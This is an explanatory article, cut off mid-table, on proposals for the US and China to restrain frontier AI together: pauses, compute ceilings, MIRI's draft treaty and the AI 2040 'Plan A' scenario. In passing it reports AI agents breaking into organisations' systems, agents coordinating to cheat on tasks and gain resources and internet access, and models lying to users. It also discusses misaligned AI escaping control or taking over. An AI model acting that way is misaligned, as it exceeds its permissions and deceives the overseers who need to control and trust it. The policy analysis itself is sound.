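# Mutual restraint between the United States and China in advanced AI

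## What mutual restraint in AI means and how it came onto the agenda

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is a strategy in which rival powers each hold back some AI development on the expectation that the other does too. They may agree to this in a treaty, or simply watch each other and adjust to what they see. The rivals are mainly the United States and China, and the AI is frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. People who favour restraint fear that AI is becoming more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it, and that neither country will slow down alone if the other might pull ahead. Opponents doubt that the other side would keep its word, or think that slowing down would do little good even if it did.

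### Forms of restraint

Proposals differ in what they would limit. A pause would stop work that raises the capabilities of the most advanced AI, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing would let capabilities keep improving, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that progress would "still seem fast". A capability ceiling is an agreed level of ability that no party may exceed until the parties raise it. Developers could advance as fast as they like below the ceiling, so a country that is behind would be free to catch up to that level.

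Other proposals leave most AI work alone and target one activity or one goal. The activity is usually automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. People worry that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model helps to build a stronger successor. The loop is "full" when humans no longer take part. The goal is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The word has become ambiguous, because since 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The phrase also appears, capitalized, in a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A politician who wants America to win at "super intelligence" may therefore not mean AI that surpasses all human ability.

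Capability is hard to measure, so many proposals use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is only a rough measure of capability. By Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 145 on the group's capabilities index. The American model Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147 but took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a hundred times as much, though Epoch AI marks that figure as speculative. A cap on compute could therefore allow Kimi K2 Thinking and prohibit Grok 4, even though a cap on capability would treat them almost alike.

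Proposals also differ in how the rivals reach agreement. They can negotiate a treaty. One of them can make a conditional pledge, a promise to hold back if, and only if, named rivals verifiably do the same. Or they can practise tacit restraint, holding back by mutual understanding with nothing in writing. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a *World Politics* article on older arms races, similarly compares negotiation, tacit bargaining and unilateral action as ways to ease an arms race. Unilateral action is not yet mutual restraint, though a state may go first in the hope that its rival will follow. The article also lists obstacles: rivals misrepresent what they are doing, have imperfect intelligence about each other, misread what they do see, and have trouble controlling their own side.

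Any of the limits can be combined with any of the forms of agreement. A treaty could impose a ceiling or a pause, and a conditional pledge could cover only automated AI research. Two people who "support restraint" may therefore want quite different things.

### Cooperation between potential enemies

In 1961, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic statement of the idea that enemies might limit their weapons together while remaining enemies. Their definition of arms control, the most widely used according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), presents it as an expansion of military strategy. They wrote that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides also have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting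 the scope and violence of a war if one comes.

States can take part in mutual restraint while still looking after their own security, without becoming friends or even disarming. They also don't need a treaty, since Schelling and Halperin's logic, according to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), covered less formal cooperative measures as well as legally binding agreements.

Supporters of restraint in AI argue that neither country wants a system that escapes human control and does harm in both, whoever built it. If that danger is real and both governments believe in it, the Cold War reasoning applies with fairly small changes. If either government thinks the danger is remote, much of the shared interest disappears and the situation looks more like plain competition. Restraint in AI also has an economic cost in peacetime that the missile negotiators did not face, because private companies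 build frontier AI and sell it to hospitals, banks and programmers, whereas missiles had no commercial customers.

Two games from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, come up constantly in this debate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. Players in a stag hunt therefore need little more than reassurance that the other will cooperate. Reassurance doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the rival has stopped racing still gains by continuing. Such players need penalties for defecting, or repeated dealings in which they would lose the other's future cooperation if they cheated.

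### Why the United States and China, and how far apart they are

According to Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Models from other countries are further behind. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored about 135 on the index, while R1, released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 139. If an agreement left out either the United States or China, the excluded country would be the one best placed to take advantage of it.

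The American advantage over China is much wider in resources than in models. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, compared with China's $12.4 billion, according to the Stanford AI Index figures in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Epoch AI calculated that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In a policy paper urging democracies to protect their lead, Anthropic describes that lead as substantial in compute but says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

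Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models mostly fell during 2026. In April CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber skills GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February, which was only four months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a similar finding from Britain's AI Security Institute, that recent open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) trailed by four to seven months in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

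On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one popular coding comparison. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects made a more careful guess that the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their main example was a Zhipu model. In September it reportedly built cyberattacks about as well as an American model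 that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly half a year, shorter in cyber skills and shrinking, but the exact figure depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of high-school competition problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78%. Easy tests understate the gap because both models score near the maximum. This is a reason to be wary of the Stanford AI Index's often-repeated figure of a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models.

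One country's lead over another is different from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that part of China's capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. China might need more than six months to close a six-month gap if American companies slowed down and also closed those channels, but it might not if they slowed down and left the channels open.

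### From a six-month pause to "Pacing the Frontier"

The idea first reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, who announced an AI company of his own that July. No major laboratory paused. Critics, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, immediately objected that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. Given the size of the lead just described, this objection has some force against a pause by American companies alone.

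Three years later the call came from employees of frontier AI developers, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few short paragraphs, on 28 July 2026. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, it argues, but there is a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It concludes that society may need the option to buy time. Yet it also says that every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

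The signatories' one request is that Washington support international work on the technical tools, rules and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They leave open whether anyone should use them. They do not call for a pause now, set a threshold for starting one, or list the specific measures needed. This modesty probably helps explain the statement's broad support, since a person can want the option of slowing down while doubting that anyone will need it.

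All 1,134 people who signed the statement by the end of the first day worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Willison (2026) recorded a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. None of the twenty signatories at the top of the page works for a Chinese company, which is a limitation in a statement about international pacing.

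One of those twenty, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Common knowledge goes further than private worry because each person also knows that the others are worried, and knows that the others know it. In a stag hunt, the lack of such knowledge can be the main obstacle to cooperation.

The signatories are individuals, so no company formally signed. OpenAI came close to an endorsement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article also noted that some co-founders and chief scientists of AI laboratories now supported a campaign once led by sceptics, academics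 and local opponents of data centres.

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real organisations on their own. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a Democratic congressman's press release of 4 August, cited those incidents as a reason to back the statement.

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, with a three-step plan for slowing down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of its publication. Unlike the July statement, these were company endorsements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. In November, Amodei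 published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and some voluntary steps by Anthropic. By then restraint was a matter for governments as well as companies, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were also meeting at summits that year.

### The positions and the disputes

People who agree that a way to slow AI development would be useful still disagree considerably about when to use it. Some think only an international halt is safe. Others want the United States and China to slow down together, under a limit that rises as safety work catches up. Still others would restrict only superintelligence and automated AI research. A more guarded position, popular with companies, is that each side should hold back only if the other does. Critics of all these proposals consider mutual restraint naive, or think it would be self-defeating because it would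 give the advantage to whoever cheats.

The disagreement is partly about AI itself, particularly whether extra time would make it safer. Much of the rest is about strategy, including whether racing is each side's best move and whether a breakout could succeed. A breakout is a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limits to gain a decisive advantage. Its success depends on the response window, the time a rival has to act before the advantage becomes decisive. It is also unclear why the country that is behind would agree to stay behind, and whether restraint can last without a treaty. Even if the two presidents strike a bargain in good faith, their governments and companies still have to keep it through elections, changes of leadership and commercial pressure from a very profitable market.

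## The view that only an international halt is safe

The most demanding position is that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it, and that every country must therefore halt frontier AI development. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, contains MIRI's draft of a treaty to bring about the halt. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers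 warn*.

### The argument for a global halt

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not level off at human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position. They cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, and they expect something similar once AI becomes as general as human intelligence.

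The next premise is that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably have goals that nobody chose. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until an AI performs well, and nobody can read the AI's goals from those numbers or change its goals by editing them. Getting an AI to pursue what people intend is called the alignment problem. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of doing something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would happen no matter who built a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Scher and colleagues make the weaker claim that alignment is far from guaranteed to succeed, and consider that enough to justify their treaty.

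They also argue that nobody is on track to solve the problem in time, because developers are still failing at easier versions of it. Users can trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds the events of summer 2026, when groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These incidents are good evidence that training doesn't yet give developers reliable control, though they are weaker evidence about what goals a far more capable system would have. But MIRI worries that the hardest problems will appear only when systems are so capable that people could no longer recover from a mistake.

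AI companies hope that AI itself will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But they object that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable systems are more dangerous to rely on. Developers would also need either to trust the systems already or to get honest work from systems they don't trust.

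The last premise is that a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone, wherever it was built, so a country can't protect itself just by declining to build one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which fits the measured gap between American and Chinese models. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. On these premises, anything less than a global halt would only delay the danger.

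A stop by one developer may still be useful. In late 2026, people who broadly agreed about the danger argued over whether to push for one. The blogger Scott Alexander favours a global pause and criticised campaigners who concentrate on getting companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a limited version in which a company stops its capabilities work and resumes if no one follows. A stop of that kind can be a way to start a global halt, and MIRI's arithmetic is an argument only against treating it as a substitute for one.

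### What the draft treaty would do

Scher and colleagues would put the treaty under an Executive Council that decides by consensus and initially includes only the United States and China. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either government could veto its actions. Other countries could join the treaty, and perhaps later the Council, but the Council could amend the treaty without their votes. Their main incentive to join is that only members could own large clusters of AI chips.

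Under the central rule, governments would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could authorise exceptions, such as for medical systems or self-driving cars.

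The table compares the main limit with figures for some well-known models. Those for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B come from the draft treaty, and the others are the Epoch AI estimates given earlier.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
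| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 500 |

Every model in the table exceeds the limit, including the oldest, GPT-4. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above it in mid-2025. Their treaty would therefore force new training below its present scale, although people could keep using existing models. They chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much compute will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 within the limit less than three years after GPT-4's release.

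To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the lower limit fairly easily but would find the upper one much harder to break.

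Governments would also ban research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

Members would first use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against outsiders and cheats. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat these acts as aggression. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a legitimate target if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent.

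Iran is not a very reassuring precedent for the most important case, a violation by the United States or China. They are the treaty's most likely violators and the members of its Council, and both have nuclear weapons. The current draft requires the Council's consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence service and its willingness to act alone. Scher and colleagues provide for independent American and Chinese verification, and they expect that leaders frightened enough to sign the treaty would also enforce it. But between these two countries, the treaty depends much more on mutual surveillance and deterrence than its international institutions suggest.

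Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to the treaty that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before the treaty took effect. During the halt, the world would work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. The last stage is to build superintelligence safely, so the halt is meant to be temporary, though it has no fixed end.

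In 2025 Scher and colleagues said that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. The politics had moved somewhat by September 2026, when world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the superintelligence race, though the pacing they called for is far short of a halt. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. The day before, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, had urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

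### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would take losses, and inspections might leak secrets. The United States would also give up its technological lead. Its great advantage is in compute, and a cap on compute would make most of that advantage useless for training new models. China would have less to lose and would gain a say over what American companies may train.

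Governments could also abuse powers to track researchers and monitor computing. Supporters of a halt reply that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, the surveillance would do harm with little benefit to justify it.

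### Is a 10% risk enough?

Many readers do not share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said their case offered a chain of thought experiments when it needed extraordinary evidence. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, though the reviewer added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

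The draft treaty is meant to be justified even if this sort of doubt remains. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify it, because societies impose strict controls on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They support the figure with a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, so an estimate of at least 10% is common among experts but not a consensus.

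If the 10% estimate is right, it is hard to think of another technology that anyone would permit on those terms, since one-tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people. But the value of a halt depends on how much of the risk it removes. Removing half would justify enormous sacrifices. If a halt only postponed the same 10% risk, it would give people now living some extra years of life but leave the danger unchanged. The argument therefore also depends on people using the extra time to make AI much safer, and on the halt holding. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

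The low figure causes a more awkward problem for keeping countries in the halt. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to the book, argues that no government that understood the danger would cheat, because AI development is "a race to suicide". A leader who expects to die from winning has no reason to race, even if others do. But the supplement grants that some state might be reckless enough to try if AI looked 95% likely to bring its creator great wealth and power and 5% likely to kill everyone.

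Ten per cent is much nearer to 5% than to certainty, so a risk large enough to make a halt desirable may be too small to make it self-enforcing. Countries that accept the modest version of the argument will then need the inspections and threats that the strong version would make almost unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition of great powers could change the odds for a doubter by making clear that it would respond with force. That could work against a single doubter outside the coalition, but it works less well if the doubter is the United States or China.

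### Can governments ban research?

Without research bans, the compute limits would soon fail. The upper limit is 100 times the lower one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, cites estimates of the yearly fall from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the same change would take under fourteen months. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually be policing ordinary computers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

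It is much less clear whether anyone could check such a ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team would still need many chips to find out which of its ideas worked. Perhaps tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, which is few enough for governments to interview many of them and to encourage whistleblowers.

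Scher reviews 28 ways of checking compliance and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the best for finding secret projects. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even at 1%, some progress would continue. Although he is the first author of a treaty that depends on these methods, he remains uncertain how easily countries could verify the bans, and warns that governments might misuse some of the methods for repression. Such doubts lead others to prefer a different approach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

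Automated AI research makes the problem much worse. A secret project staffed by humans needs scarce experts, who may talk, but once models can do the research, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The halt therefore has to come before anyone trains a model that could automate AI research. MIRI argues against waiting because no one can say exactly where that point lies.

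This reasoning also counts against the 2025 draft. Its authors thought it technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, partly because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to help create superintelligence. The draft therefore lets existing models keep running. Since then, as *Pacing the Frontier* noted, automated AI research has started to look close, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the work by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, governments would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would make the treaty more intrusive and harder to verify than the 2025 draft.

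### Who decides when the halt ends?

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of successes in alignment research, a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious international AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. In practice, the Executive Council would decide, and the United States and China could each veto any relaxation. A government that expected to fall behind once development resumed would have a motive to find the safety evidence unconvincing.

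Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Setting such criteria is difficult because the conditions that best track the danger are hard to judge. An expert consensus on alignment would be highly relevant, but somebody has to choose the experts, and governments may not accept their verdict. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but the halt would then end whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to resume development as fast as possible. If the halt ends only when a particular country joins an international project, that country can prolong the halt by staying out.

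Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which the governments would have to approve. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would let the member respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

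Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer a long halt that leaders can shorten. If the two governments disagree about whether AI has become safe, the halt continues under MIRI's draft until both are satisfied, but under Finke's plan it lapses unless they agree to extend it. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty will want MIRI's rule. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects great benefits from AI could reasonably choose Finke's, and might find it easier to persuade a government to sign.

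## The view that rivals should slow down together under a rising ceiling

Some people who share much of MIRI's alarm would still let AI improve while an agreement is in force. They want the United States and China to adopt a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it gradually, so that neither country gets ahead of the other or of the safety work. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the group. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with superintelligent AI either killing everyone or giving a few people irreversible power.

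In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast, but the announcement of *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan its authors know of. In a late-July 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the authors give between 5% and 20% odds that anything like this plan, Plan A, will happen. Even if it does, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

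### How Plan A would work

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that Plan A is basically an arms control deal. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president reaches an agreement with China. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms are meant to hold up even if both sides try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

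The governments would begin with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can manufacture them. Washington and Beijing would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did. The governments would then locate existing chips. Most are in data centres far too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records would lead to most of the others, though the authors assume that a small share would stay hidden.

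Nearly all the chips would go into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so work would have to start well before a deal in 2029. Data centres that serve customers would keep their users' activity private. Those that train new models would publish logs, including the training methods, though companies would not have to release the finished models. Each government would still regulate its own companies, but everyone could see what the other side's companies were doing.

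With these checks in place, both governments start raising the ceiling in the early 2030s, at the same time and rate. American and Chinese companies train stronger models in the licensed data centres, and people in every country can use the results. Without a deal, AI in the scenario would have matched top human experts in practically every profession by 2030. Under the ceiling it gets there in the mid-2030s, and both countries then stop raising the limit. They spend the next few years using these systems to work on alignment, among other things, and can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

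In the story, they solve it. Around 2040 the governments trust their AI systems enough to let them make the final decision on matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this last step is quick only for the sake of the narrative. He would wait until 2100 if the systems said they needed that long to be sure.

The proposal would also let the two countries undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapses, because a renewed race would otherwise be faster than the one they had stopped. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country would build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States somewhere like Mongolia and China somewhere like Canada. New chips would also shut down unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Either government could then destroy what the other had built since the deal,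 and both would return to roughly their position in 2029.

This arrangement also determines how high the ceiling is, because the proposal includes no formula for it. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on a new method that Washington considers dangerous and Beijing considers fine. Kokotajlo expects the Americans to protest, then perhaps to impose tariffs, and to destroy the data centres only if they are terrified. In practice, the ceiling is the most each government can do without frightening the other into wrecking both countries' AI industries.

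### Why an agreement can also be too slow

Plan A warns against a fast race for much the same reasons as MIRI, and adds the danger of a world war if one country seems about to gain overwhelming power. Kokotajlo's colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Unlike proposals for a long halt, Plan A argues that development under an agreement can also be too slow.

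The main worry is that the agreement will collapse before anyone has made good use of it. Alexander gives two examples. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using hidden chips might also succeed eventually, though the authors think it would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would gradually undermine Plan A's inspections, as they would MIRI's compute limits.

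Alexander has a further reason, which the main text omits. AI might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. Each year of delay lowers the risk from AI but prolongs exposure to these other risks, so at some point further delay adds more risk than it removes. He thinks that point is decades away.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, and around ten of them began with the two countries interested in something like Plan A. In one, the players cut computing power severely without requiring any transparency. Few people could work with the AI systems, so safety research barely advanced. A new administration then abandoned the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games that ended this way. They illustrate how a badly designed slowdown could fail, but they are weak evidence of how likely that is, because the group that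 wrote the plan also wrote the rules of the games.

Among the historical examples, the Iran deal supports the authors' pessimism, but the START treaties lasted much longer than the decade or so that Plan A needs. Kokotajlo would extend the slowdown if alignment was going badly or the deal looked stable, and might shorten it if the safety evidence was good and the next government was likely to abandon the deal. When a commenter argued for banning new models, one of the authors replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project that a complete shutdown might be better than Plan A. The choice between a shutdown and Plan A depends largely on how long an agreement could last.

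### Why a slowed world would still grow quickly

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. A capability ceiling limits how good each AI can be, but not how many copies people run. In the scenario, each copy does the work of a top expert, only faster and more cheaply. The number of AI workers grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, and the authors expect it to double once or twice a year, while the human population grows by a percent or two. At first there are too few AI workers to affect the economy much. Once they outnumber people, the whole economy grows almost as fast as their number does.

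Annual growth reaches about 85% by 2032 or 2033. Governments find this destabilising and limit growth to about one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computing power and robots. They pay the proceeds to the public as a "citizens' dividend". According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. According to a footnote in the scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out at roughly 70% a year.

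These numbers are best read as illustrations, because they depend on AI matching top experts at everything and on robot production expanding without serious shortages of materials, energy or permits. Kokotajlo also makes a more modest claim that depends on much weaker assumptions. He thinks that if AI stopped improving today, businesses would spend the next 20 years finding uses for existing models, with an effect comparable to the internet's. That alone is a fair answer to the worry that a ceiling would mean stagnation, though it will not satisfy people who compare the slowed world with an even faster one.

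### Plan B and the other alternatives

The scenario gives the American president five options in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo describes them as points on a spectrum.

| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| S ("shut it all down") | Stops the creation of new AI but lets existing models run | Agreement | As long as the deal lasts |
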